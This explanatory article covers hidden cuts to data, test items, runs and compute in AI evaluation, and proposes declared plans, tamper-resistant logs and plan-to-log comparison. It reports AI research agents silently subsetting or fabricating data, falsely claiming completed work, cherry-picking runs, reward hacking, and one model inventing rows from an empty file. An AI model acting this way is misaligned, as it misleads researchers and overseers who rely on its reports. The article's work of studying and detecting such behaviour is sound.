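# Hidden Reductions of Data, Evaluation and Compute in AI Development

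## What a hidden reduction is and how it enters a pipeline

Developers describe AI models with numbers, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or the share of software bugs it repairs. Each number comes from a pipeline, the series of steps from raw data through training and testing to a reported result. A hidden reduction is a cut in the pipeline's data, test items, runs or computing power that the report of the result omits. The resulting number usually looks like any other, but it measures something narrower than its name implies.

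In the training half of a pipeline, a program adjusts a model's weights (the numerical values that determine its behaviour) on a dataset and saves the result as a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment. In the testing half, software called a harness gives the model its tasks, tools and limits and scores the outcome. The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items with a rule for marking them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks and splits the testing half into five steps: assembling the items, wording the prompts, having the model generate answers, extracting and marking those answers, and combining the marks into a score. Each step works on the output of the one before, so a loss at any step affects the final score, often without being visible in it.

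### A limit left on

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 in each of ten subjects, stored in order of subject. A full run takes hours, so a developer sets a limit of 100 questions to check that the harness works. Once it does, she swaps in the finished model and starts what she thinks is the full test, but she forgets to remove the limit. The harness loads the first 100 questions, all on anatomy, marks 82 answers correct, divides by 100 and prints 82%. She reports this as the model's score on the benchmark, without mentioning the limit.

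Nothing here would trigger an error message, and the division is right, but the denominator, the number of items or runs by which one divides successes to get a score, has changed. Readers will assume it is 1,000 when it is 100. The developer tested a subsample, a part of a dataset or benchmark that stands in for the whole. Her result fits any whole-benchmark score from 8.2% (every remaining answer wrong) to 98.2% (every one right). She might add a confidence interval, a range around a score, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a set share of repetitions, usually 95%. For 82 out of 100, the interval runs from roughly 74% to 89%. But the method assumes that she drew the 100 questions at random from the 1,000, and she tested only the anatomy questions.

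In lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for testing language models, this setting is the `--limit` option. The developers tell users in *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* never to report results from it as benchmark scores. According to the program's *Entry Points* documentation, a value below 1 means a share of the items, so 0.1 runs a tenth of the benchmark, but a user who enters 1 to run all of it gets a single item.

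The developer could have caught the mistake in the run log, which records what the software loaded, executed and produced during the run. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, writes such a log for every task. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log holds the settings, the model's name, the token use, any errors, and every item with its input, output and score. A log of the anatomy run would hold 100 items. The reduction is still hidden from readers of the report, because they seldom get the log.

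### What a pipeline can lose

In the anatomy case, test items were lost. Training data can also be lost without anyone noticing, for example when a loading script reads only eight of ten files or a filter removes more rows than intended. The test may still be sound and the model's score accurate. But the loss undermines claims about what caused the score, such as a claim that training on a certain dataset raises performance by four points, when the model saw only part of that dataset.

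A hidden reduction can remove runs as well as items. A run is one execution from start to finish, and testers repeat runs because the results vary. Much of the variation comes from the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator and so determines, for example, the order of a model's training data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and runs several because results vary between attempts. Cutting five runs to one doesn't necessarily raise or lower the score, but it leaves no way to see how much the score varies between runs.

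Compute, the processing work that goes into training a model or getting an answer from it, can also be cut. A training run might make one pass through the data instead of the planned three. In testing, compute is usually measured in tokens, the units in which language models read and write text, each typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write on one task. A model that runs out of budget halfway through a long problem fails it, even if it could have solved it with more. The options for UK AISI's *inspect eval* also include caps on each item's messages, running time or dollar cost, and a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The default effort varies by provider and by model, so a tester who doesn't change the setting may not know what level of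 effort was tested.

When a model sits behind a company's interface, it is hard to separate the question of how much compute was used from the question of which model used it. The served model is the one that answers calls to that interface, with its settings and limits, and it may not be the one a tester has in mind. Inspect has an option for fallback models, which answer in place of a Claude model when Anthropic's safety classifiers refuse a request. With that option on, a single score can combine answers from two models.

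### Disclosed economies

Most cuts are harmless, and many are sensible. SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software faults, has 2,294 tasks, and WebArena, a test of using websites, has 812. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) estimates that running such sets in full costs thousands of dollars per model. A laboratory that runs 200 of the tasks and says so saves money without misleading anyone. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call subsetting "rational" and identify hiding it as the problem. They use the term "silent subsetting" for a partial test whose report omits the cut or how the testers chose the subset.

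Berriche and colleagues disclose a reduction in their own audit. SecBench, one of their eight benchmarks, has a published size of 47,910 questions. Its makers released only 3,000 of them, of which 661 are multiple-choice questions in English. Berriche and colleagues scored those 661, under 1.5% of the published number. They report both figures and the reason for the difference, so readers know which part of SecBench the result covers.

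In their audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi give a report full credit for disclosing a cut only if it states a number. "500 problems from SWE-bench Verified" passes, while "the test set", with its size given only in another document, gets half credit. That standard seems about right, though people who read only the headline table will still miss a figure in an appendix. The harm from vague reporting is easy to underestimate. They began the audit after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they knew that the testers had used different software around the model, but they still could not tell which score to cite.

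A reader can recognise a cut only by comparing what was used with something larger. The best standard is a declared plan, which is written and fixed before the run and states what data, items, runs and compute the developer will use. Its most useful part is the expected-run list, which names every run the developer must account for, whether it succeeds or fails. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026), a preprint that proposes such plans for AI research agents, gives the example of 24 planned training jobs of which 20 succeed. The final record has to account for all 24, and a job that needed three attempts still counts as one. Where no plan exists, the benchmark's name sets the standard by default, so "SWE-bench" with no qualification implies 2,294 tasks.

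### Where hidden cuts come from

Leftover settings are the most mundane source of hidden reductions. In *Run full eval*, the user meg-huggingface on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, changed a line in a testing script that had read `LIMIT = 3`, which meant three items per task. The developer remembered to change it, but the only safeguard was a comment beside the line that the value "should be None for actual evaluations".

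Crashes and timeouts can remove items from a test without anyone choosing to. Inspect by default stops a test at the first error, but a tester with an unreliable connection can set it to tolerate errors in, say, up to 10% of items. The failed items then receive no score, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. Suppose 20 of 200 items fail this way and the model solves 108 of the rest. Its score is 60% over the 180 items that finished, but 54% over all 200. Inspect prints a warning, but the warning won't appear in a results table copied into a paper. An item that hits a time or token limit, by contrast, stays in the denominator and nearly always counts as wrong, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. A slow model can therefore lose points or have items dropped, depending on whether it hits a limit or an error first. Retries add a subtler bias, because a fault that affects only certain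 inputs gives the model extra chances to succeed on them.

AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools, now run many experiments themselves, and they can cut corners to save time. In *AutoSFT*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave an agent ten hours to improve a small model by repeatedly choosing training data and retraining. The data grew to 264,000 rows over the first four rounds, then shrank in every later round, down to 69,000. The paper's plausible explanation is that once the agent had a checkpoint worth keeping, its objective gave it no reward for using more data, while saving time allowed another attempt. When the researchers replaced the time limit with target scores, the shrinkage stopped. Because they report all of this openly, the case shows a motive for hidden reductions but is not itself one.

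*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports hidden reductions found while testing two systems that carry research from idea to finished paper. In one experiment, 30% of the test labels were flipped at random, so an honest method could score only about 70%. One run of Agent Laboratory, one of the two systems, reported 71%, and the code showed that it had used only a subset of the benchmark. In another run it had invented a dataset, and the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither run's paper mentioned the change.

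A provider's limits can invalidate a test. SecEval, another of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, allows the model five tokens for its answer, which is enough for a letter. But Microsoft's Azure service, through which they accessed OpenAI's GPT-5.4, rejects any request for fewer than 16 tokens, so every request failed. The harness searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident, and produced a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%. Providers also change the model behind a name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that two papers six months apart may both report results for "GPT-4o" that came from different models.

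Finally, people choose what to publish. A team might train a model with five random seeds, get scores of 61, 63, 64, 66 and 71, and report only the 71. One run did score 71, but the average is 65, and the paper has in effect dropped four of the five runs. Luo and colleagues treat this as a form of post-hoc selection, which means looking at many results and presenting the favourable one. Waks and Glocker point out that other sciences documented this practice long before AI agents could do the same.

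A model could also make a cut deliberately, whether it is the one being tested or the one running the experiment.

### Why intent matters little for the arithmetic

Let *N* be the number of items in a benchmark and *n* the number that a tester counted. Let *s* be the score on the counted items and *u* the score the model would have had on the rest. The score on the whole benchmark is then

(*n*/*N*) × *s* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × *u*.

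Reporting *s* as the benchmark score assumes that *u* equals *s*. That may be nearly true if the missing items are a random sample and many items were counted. It fails when the missing items differ from the rest, for example when long tasks are the ones that time out. A limit that drops 900 questions leaves the same gap whether someone forgot about it or set it deliberately.

The most extreme case that Berriche and colleagues found seems to involve no bad faith. On one task of CTI-Bench, a benchmark about cyber threats, the scoring rule leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator. Google's Gemma-4 gave 1,000 answers, of which the software could read only two, and both were correct. The model therefore scored 100.0% under the rule, but would have scored 0.2% if all 1,000 answers had counted. Neither figure is a useful measure of the model, which scored 70.9% on the same task once Berriche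 and colleagues had standardised the prompts, the limits and the way answers were read. Counting all the answers exposed the fault, but they needed new answers to get a usable score.

Waks and Glocker list six ways in which a research agent's study can drift from its approved plan, including vanished runs, and none requires deception. Intent still matters for what a reviewer does next. A forgotten setting calls for a corrected rerun, but someone who deliberately picked the best of five seeds has probably made similar choices elsewhere, so the reviewer has reason to reopen their other results.

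## How often AI research agents do less than they were asked

Published estimates of how often AI research agents do less than they were asked range from about 5% to about 50% of runs. Much of the spread is because some studies count every departure from the instructions, while others count only the hidden ones, which the agent's paper leaves out. The agents also differ a lot, and the earliest studies tested systems that are now old.

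### A test with a known ceiling

In that earliest study, Luo and colleagues tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that no model could have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule labels "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The researchers generated 20,000 items for training, 5,000 for validation (comparing versions of a model during development) and 10,000 for testing. Without telling the systems, they flipped 30% of the labels in half of the runs and 20% in the other half, which limited an honest score to about 70% or 80%. In half of the runs, they left the training labels unchanged.

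Luo and colleagues designed this experiment to catch systems that look at the test answers. Neither system did, but both sometimes replaced the data they were given with a subset or with made-up data. Agent Laboratory did this in two of its 20 runs, once with each. The AI Scientist v2 did it in five of its 20 runs, although its prompt included a script for loading the full datasets. Two of those five runs scored 100% where the ceiling was 80%, and two more scored 100% and 97.48% where it was 70%.

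Scores like those would make a reader suspicious, but the others would not. The fifth run of The AI Scientist v2 scored 80.3% against a ceiling of 80%, and Agent Laboratory scored 66% on its invented dataset, against a ceiling of 70%.

Seven runs out of 40 is 17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 32%. Between three and seven of these cuts were hidden. Both Agent Laboratory papers omitted the change, but Luo and colleagues write only that the papers of The AI Scientist v2 "sometimes" did. They attribute the behaviour to the systems' internal feedback, which seems to favour quick routes to a high score and doesn't enforce the intended procedure. The rate is also for old models, since The AI Scientist v2 used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, to write its code.

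Another experiment in the same paper examined how the two systems discard whole runs. Each system scores its own finished attempts and carries only the best one forward. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five attempts each, whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the attempt with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the bottom-ranked attempt in 200 trials. Afterwards it picked that attempt 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Selecting attempts this way automates the practice of training with five seeds and publishing only the luckiest result.

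The systems also chose badly when the instructions allowed them to use only part of the material. Luo and colleagues gave them a list of 20 benchmarks in five tiers of difficulty, without revealing the tiers, and asked them to choose four. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest tier when the list showed the best previous score on each benchmark, and 18.0% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four on the list. So the part of a dataset that an agent keeps may be far from a random sample, and a score on that part is then a poor guide to performance on the rest.

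### Claims of work that never happened

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested much newer agents on real scientific problems. Ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at a US Department of Energy laboratory, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from quantum computing to materials science. They also specified what a successful follow-up had to contain. Nine agents attempted all 15, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs.

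Little in the set-up forced the agents to do less than they were asked. They had no time limit and used hardware chosen in consultation with the scientists, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times if they stopped before finishing. The instructions also stated the rules of conduct, for example that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. That figure is a poor estimate of how often agents cut work, because a submission fails if it breaks a single item, and the items also cover faults such as misleading comparisons. (Accepting submissions that passed 90% of the items would still have left 104 failures.) False claims of completed work, the fault most directly related to hidden reductions, appeared in 68 submissions, just over half. In 85 submissions the numbers in the submitted paper contradicted the recorded evidence,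 and in 90 the paper didn't match its own code. Many submissions had more than one of these faults.

The agents' records varied widely. Each count here is out of 15 submissions:

| Agent | Failed the integrity check | Falsely claimed completed work | Reported numbers that contradict the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
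| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 12 | 14 |

A reviewer who knows which model ran an experiment should therefore start from that model's record rather than the average. False claims appeared in 11 submissions with Claude Opus 5, two with Claude Opus 5.5 and one with GPT-6 Astra. The samples are small, but differences of that size are unlikely to be due to chance.

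To find out why the work fell short, Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories, the complete records of what an agent did on a task. In 21 of them, about a third, the agent replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal without permission. They call this self-directed scope reduction and note that such changes can be reasonable in research. Their definition covers unauthorised cuts whether or not the agent concealed them, so the papers may have reported some of these cuts.

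Lenient self-verification was much more common, appearing in 58 of the 64 trajectories. The agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. This may be the worse problem for someone judging the final paper, because the agent can confidently state that the work is complete when it has accidentally left something out.

The evidence needed to settle such questions was often missing. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were absent or inadequate, including training logs for each random seed, records of attempted work, and a dated plan written before the evaluation runs. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a run failed or never took place.

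### "41/41" runs complete

One of the inspected trajectories shows how a cut can go unnoticed in every later check. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernel, a type of mathematical function, at two values of a setting called *n*ₖ, 6 and 7. But its launcher, the script that starts the experiments, included the four families only at 7. Because the four experiments at 6 were never scheduled, they couldn't crash, time out or produce an error message.

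Next the agent wrote a completion checker. The checker took its list of expected runs from the launcher, which already lacked the four experiments, instead of from the original plan. It found an output for every run on the list and reported "41/41" complete, although the plan had 45 runs. In later reviews the agent relied on the checker and never tested whether it covered the plan, so the gap remained.

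All 41 runs did finish, but 41 was the wrong denominator. The count is misleading because "41/41" gives readers more reason to trust the paper than no count at all. A checker can't detect a run that is missing from its own list, which is the main argument for settling the list of expected runs before anyone writes the launcher.

There is no sign that the agent meant to skip anything. Lee and colleagues present the case as an example of lenient self-verification. If they gave other gaps of this kind the same label, their count of 21 trajectories with reduced scope understates how many ended with less work than planned.

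### How far to trust these counts

Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, although it is also the agent with the best record in the table. It graded each submission four times, with a majority deciding each item, and gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of a sample of 52 submissions. Claude Opus 5.5, which they tried as an alternative judge, did so for 57.7%. Because consistent verdicts can still be wrong, it matters that they also compared the judge's verdicts with the scientists' own criticisms, and the two agreed completely on whether a paper had met its goal. The papers in that comparison came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra grades its own work.

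In a different test, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found no significant favouritism when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged agents that included models from their own families. That is mildly reassuring, though it concerns older models and a simpler judgement. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other agents is the number in the table that needs the most caution. Favouritism is a weaker explanation for the other agents' poor results, because a judge's leniency towards itself would not obviously lead it to report false faults in others.

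The paper also gives inconsistent totals for the number of submissions. Its results cover 135, but the passage on the inspected trajectories describes a sample of 64 from "105 submissions" by all nine agents. With 15 papers each, nine agents would produce 135 submissions and seven would produce 105. The description of the experiment lists only seven models, omitting GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Lee and colleagues probably added those two late and didn't update every passage. If so, the figure of 21 in 64 may come mostly or entirely from the other seven agents, and it could be too high for the two added later.

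### Cuts that the agent discloses

An agent can do far less than its instructions require and still be open about it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. It had six days for each, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The papers' original authors reviewed both results as conference submissions and rejected them.

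Both agents did too little at almost every stage. They tested ideas in experiments too small to detect the effect in question, then dropped the ideas when nothing showed up. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and were encouraged to use it.

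Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. If anything, the agents tended to do the opposite, starting with attractive claims and giving them up for negative results. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check them and caught all five. Seven of the 11 project collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected cherry-picking or something like it.

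A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in experiments that were too small, but for almost the opposite reason. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, most of it on testing hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate solution only when little money was left. It too reported its negative finding openly.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 papers and falsely claimed completed work in nine. The difference could reflect the teams' standards, since Kirgis and colleagues looked for concealment that made a conclusion more compelling, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between the paper and the record. It could also be chance. If 40% of this model's papers are free of false claims, as six out of 15 would suggest, two papers would both be free of them 16% of the time.

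Disclosing a smaller experiment protects readers only if the agent also narrows its conclusions to match. In one of the projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the agent tested a handful of signals that might reveal a change in a model's input data. None worked, and the agent concluded that no such signal existed. Although anyone could see which tests it had run, the reviewer, who had worked on the same question himself, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

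Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) found the same weakness in a different setting. For *SciIntegrity-Bench*, they built 33 research tasks that no agent could complete honestly, for instance because a data file was empty, and ran seven models on each. Agents often mentioned a limitation in a separate section but left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged, so a search for disclaimers would have passed these reports. The researchers found outright misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%). Including runs whose methods were merely poor raises the share to 34.2%.

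In one of their categories, which comes close to the definition of a hidden reduction, the agent silently simplifies the task and claims to have met the original requirements. Only one of 21 runs did this. That rate is at the low end of the published range, but with so few runs the true rate could easily be several times higher. The researchers also labelled the runs themselves and didn't measure how closely they agreed with one another.

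Separating disclosed cuts from hidden ones takes more than reading the agent's paper. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 trajectories by running eight pairings of a model and a harness on 100 tasks drawn from published science. They sorted the failures into 45 patterns, many of which, they note, leave no trace in the final report. An agent may claim a result that its code doesn't produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran. On 50 trajectories labelled by experts, a judging agent with access to the code, data and logs found 80.7% of the labelled failures, while a model that read only the transcript, in one pass, found 63.5%. The judging agent also had a more detailed procedure, so access to the files may not explain the whole gap, but a detection experiment by Luo and colleagues also suggests that such access helps.

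Fei and colleagues report that the same patterns recurred in all eight pairings of model and harness, including those with the strongest models. They conclude that the models are at fault, not any particular harness. Their design doesn't fully support this conclusion. Six models ran in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI. Because no model ran in two harnesses, the study can't isolate the effect of the harness. The recurrence does show that switching to another of the tested pairings wouldn't have eliminated the patterns.

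### What raises or lowers the rate

Removing a deadline may help when the deadline is the agent's reason for cutting scope, but it isn't a general remedy. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the agent stopped shrinking its training data once they replaced the time limit with target scores. But the agents that Lee and colleagues tested had no time limit and still cut the scope in a third of the inspected trajectories. When Lee and colleagues compared different papers by the same agent, those that had taken longer were no more likely to satisfy the integrity rules.

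The wording of the instructions has a clearer effect, mainly on whether the agent admits doing less than it was asked. Yang and colleagues ran the three of their tasks that had empty or badly insufficient data under two versions of the agent's general instructions. One version forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure until its report was finished, and the other omitted those orders. Seven models did each task three times under each version, for 63 runs per version.

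With the pressure, agents completed the report with synthetic data in 36 runs and failed to disclose it in 13 of them. Without it, they used synthetic data in 35 runs and failed to disclose it in two. Removing the pressure barely changed how often agents used synthetic data, but it raised the share of those runs that disclosed it from 64% to 94%.

In one case from the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a sensor data file with nine column headings and no rows. Without disclosing that the data was missing, it reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average values for vibration and temperature, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that didn't appear in the data.

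The 63 runs per version amount to only about 21 separate cases, because a given model nearly always made the same choice about synthetic data when it repeated a task. Even so, undisclosed fabrication fell in each of the three rounds, from five to one, four to one and four to none. The paper's statement that all seven models made up data in every one of these tasks can't be right as worded, since the table shows it in 36 of 63 runs. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary cuts, because an honest agent had to give up on these tasks, whereas an agent that trains on half a dataset could have used all of it. Still, orders never to stop or report failure are easy to remove from a prompt, and there seems to be little reason to keep them.

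Telling an agent to behave well has been less effective. Prasad and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means raising a score without making a real improvement. Each of their three tasks contains a shortcut that works on the public test set but fails on a hidden one. In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up part of the answer. The study tested remedies that developers might also try against cuts in data or compute, although these shortcuts are not such cuts themselves.

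Across seven agents, the judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. When Prasad and colleagues added a rule that warned against leakage, duplicated data and similar tricks, the rate fell from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that small drop came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Most of the agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in the large majority of runs where they cheated, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause.

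In preliminary experiments by Prasad and colleagues on other datasets, telling agents to keep a log eliminated cheating, though the sample was small. In some runs of the main study, they also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it and briefly justify their judgment. Agents cheated in 40 of 71 runs (56.3%) with this added reflection and 35 of 63 (55.6%) without it. Prasad and colleagues take this as a failure to reproduce the early effect. However, every version of the main study included an instruction to keep a log, so the comparison tests the added reflection, not logging itself. The few preliminary runs are not enough evidence to rely on logs as a deterrent.

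The logs showed that one agent, Kimi K2.5, often did too little. It recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. Its overall reward hacking rate was 20.8%, by far the lowest of the seven agents, but the rate was 46.8% among runs with at least one recorded experiment.

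## Recording the plan and the run so that they can be compared

An agent that keeps its own log can leave it empty, as Kimi K2.5 did in more than half of its judged runs. Even a complete log records only what happened, so it has no entry for a run that never started. A reviewer can notice the missing run only by comparing the log with an earlier plan that lists the run.

A developer first writes the declared plan, including the expected-run list, and freezes it. The developer also states which changes the plan allows, then logs the work through a channel that the agent can't alter. Finally, someone compares the log with the plan line by line.

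### Fixing the plan

Waks and Glocker call their version of a declared plan a study contract. It has eight parts: the question and the widest claim the study may make, the exact data, the methods to compare, the measures and decision rules, the expected-run list, the evidence each claim needs, a record of who approved the plan, and the rules for changing it. For a single benchmark test, a few lines can cover most of this. For example, "All 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, one attempt each, at most 200,000 tokens per task, unfinished tasks count as wrong" gives a reviewer four details to check that "Evaluate on SWE-bench" leaves out.

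The expected-run list should have one line per run, with an identifier such as "method B, seed 7" that every later record reuses. Whoever writes the list should base it on the study's question rather than the launch script, because the checker in the "41/41" case copied the script's list, including its gap.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse brain scans, adds the files that a run must produce and the conditions under which it may stop. In its sample plan, the agent must stop if it has made no progress after three rounds of work and criticism, or if it has used up its compute. Written stopping rules help anyone looking for cuts to distinguish them from runs that ended early for good reasons.

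Once the plan is ready, the developer can publish a hash of it, a short string that a program calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. Outsiders can then check later that the plan hasn't changed. Kim (2026) did this for *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, a study in which 16 separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 searched a database of 12,499 porous materials for the best one at storing methane. Before launch, he published a hash that covered the agents' instructions, their assignment to groups, the budgets, the scoring rules and the analysis plan.

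Waks and Glocker point out that a plan's hash in a report doesn't show that the software followed the plan if nobody tied the program to it. They propose a chain of hashes that covers the approved plan, the version of the program that turns it into jobs, the settings of each job and the results. The chain would expose a later edit to any of these, but someone would still have to compare the job settings with what the plan meant, in case the program turned the plan into the wrong jobs from the start.

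### Stating which changes are allowed

A plan soon becomes useless if it doesn't allow for experiments going wrong. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, studied AI agents that pass each other internal data instead of text. For their main comparison, they planned five random seeds, with 500 items per condition for each seed. Before seeing any results, they also wrote a rule that if a seed couldn't finish in one condition, they would replace it with the next whole number in every condition.

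In two of the paper's tests, the run with seed 46 ran out of memory twice at the same point. The researchers replaced seed 46 with seed 47 and kept the partial output without reading it. Rerunning only the condition that crashed would have left the conditions with different seeds, and choosing a replacement after reading the output would have let the researchers favour a result. They had also ruled out using smaller batches to save memory. A table in the paper lists all six departures from the plan, including this one, and the effect of each on the results.

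Kim made a larger cut in an amendment before launch, from the planned 20 agents for ten days each to 16 agents for seven days. To avoid choosing which agents to drop, he kept the first eight in each of two groups from the assignment he had already sealed. He also logged five amendments made after sealing the plan, none of which changed the task, the simulation rules or the hidden answers used for scoring.

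It isn't always obvious from a setting's name whether changing it needs approval. Waks and Glocker give the example of batch size, the number of training examples a program processes before it updates the weights. An engineer may change it to suit the hardware, but the change can also affect how well the model learns. The plan therefore has to mark each setting as free to change or fixed.

### What the run log must hold

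Waks and Glocker assume that the log reaches the reviewer by a path the agent can't alter. Otherwise, the record could have been false from the start, and hashes would show only that nobody had changed it since. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes one way to meet this condition. Its testing system, TRACE, gives each run its own process and a fresh workspace, and attaches a logger that the agent doesn't see. The logger stores everything sent to the model before each call, every tool use and every change to the workspace's files.

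Telling agents not to touch each other's files protects those files less than a technical barrier would. Kim's agents shared one account on a computing cluster and were told to stay in their own folders. A fault in a shared directory delivered one agent's draft report to another and overwrote a third agent's record of its progress. Both affected agents noticed, and no reported value changed, but a run log in the same directory would have been just as vulnerable.

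The log needs enough detail for a reviewer to match each attempt with a line of the plan:

| Log entry | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Run identifier from the expected-run list | Which planned run each attempt belongs to |
| Identifier of every test item or training example | Whether a limit, filter or crash removed any |
| Hash of each input and output file | Whether the run used the planned files and whether anyone changed the results later |
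| Every setting in force, including defaults | Whether a trial limit stayed on |
| Tokens and processing time used | Whether the run stopped far short of its budget |
| Exit state: finished, failed, timed out or cancelled | Whether unsuccessful runs disappeared from the report |
| Every retry, with its reason | Whether some runs got extra chances to succeed |

The record of each setting should come from the part of the software that acted on it. In a small trial by Cheng and colleagues, a label on every condition said that the program had not changed the data passed between agents, although the event logs showed that it had altered the data as planned. A check for the intended differences between conditions caught the mistake before the main runs. If the label had been the only record, a reviewer would have concluded that the experiment never took place.

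### Why a status message is not enough

By convention, a program returns the number zero when it ends successfully. RASPA, the simulation program in Kim's study, can also return zero after a fatal error in its input. Kim therefore counted a simulation as successful only if it produced the expected output files.

He adopted that as a general rule after a trial with two agents exposed more than a dozen faults in which a success signal referred to the wrong thing. One script would have supplied the wrong database while reporting it as verified. In a similar problem elsewhere in the set-up, a check that looked for an English confirmation failed silently because the cluster printed its messages in Korean.

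With AI agents, the status message may be just the agent's own reply. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to return some text and change the code or result files. It replied that both folders were empty and that it was starting from scratch. The reply passed the check for non-empty text, but the check for changed files failed. A system that checked only for a reply would have moved on with no code written.

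Checking that a file exists isn't enough either, because it might be left over from an earlier attempt or hold 400 results where the plan called for 500. *Beyond Execution* (2026) uses the term "methodological hallucinations" for silent departures from the planned experiment in code that runs without error. To find these, a checker has to open the file, count the results and compare their identifiers and settings with the plan.

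### Comparing the records: 24 planned runs, 20 successes

Waks and Glocker's example of 24 planned runs shows why the comparison matters. Suppose a developer wants to compare two training methods, A and B, using 12 random seeds for each. Twenty runs succeed, and the full account looks like this:

| Outcome | Planned runs | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 17 | 17 |
| Finished after one or more retries | 3 | 7 |
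| Training failed to settle on useful weights | 3 | 3 |
| Never started | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 27 |

A careless report might give the success rate as 20 out of 20, by counting only the runs with results, or as 20 out of 27, by counting attempts. Even carefully grouping the attempts by run would give a total of only 23, because the run that never started left nothing in the log. The correct total of 24 can be found only in the expected-run list.

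Suppose that all 12 runs of method A finished, with an average score of 70%, while the eight finished runs of method B averaged 73%. Method B seems three points better, but all four missing runs belong to it. Waks and Glocker stress that accounting for all 24 runs doesn't mean dividing every average by 24. The developer should have written a rule beforehand for how to treat missing results.

Suppose the rule assigns a score of 50%, the expected result of guessing on a two-choice test, to any run whose training failed, and requires a rerun after any fault unrelated to the method. The run that never started is then carried out and scores 73%. Method B's average becomes (9 × 73 + 3 × 50) / 12, or about 67%, which puts method A ahead. If a power cut had stopped the three failed runs instead, the same rule would have required reruns, and B might have kept its lead. A developer who chooses the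 rule after seeing the scores can therefore, in effect, choose which method comes out ahead.

The comparison has to go in both directions. Checking each planned run against the log finds missing runs, and checking each logged run against the plan finds extra ones, such as a thirteenth seed that someone added because the first twelve gave disappointing results. Waks and Glocker's prototype reports the number of planned runs, unresolved runs, unplanned runs and retries. Their published example has four planned runs, no unresolved or unplanned runs, and two retries, so it shows that the bookkeeping works but not how well it would work with hundreds of runs.

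### What reviewers miss without the plan

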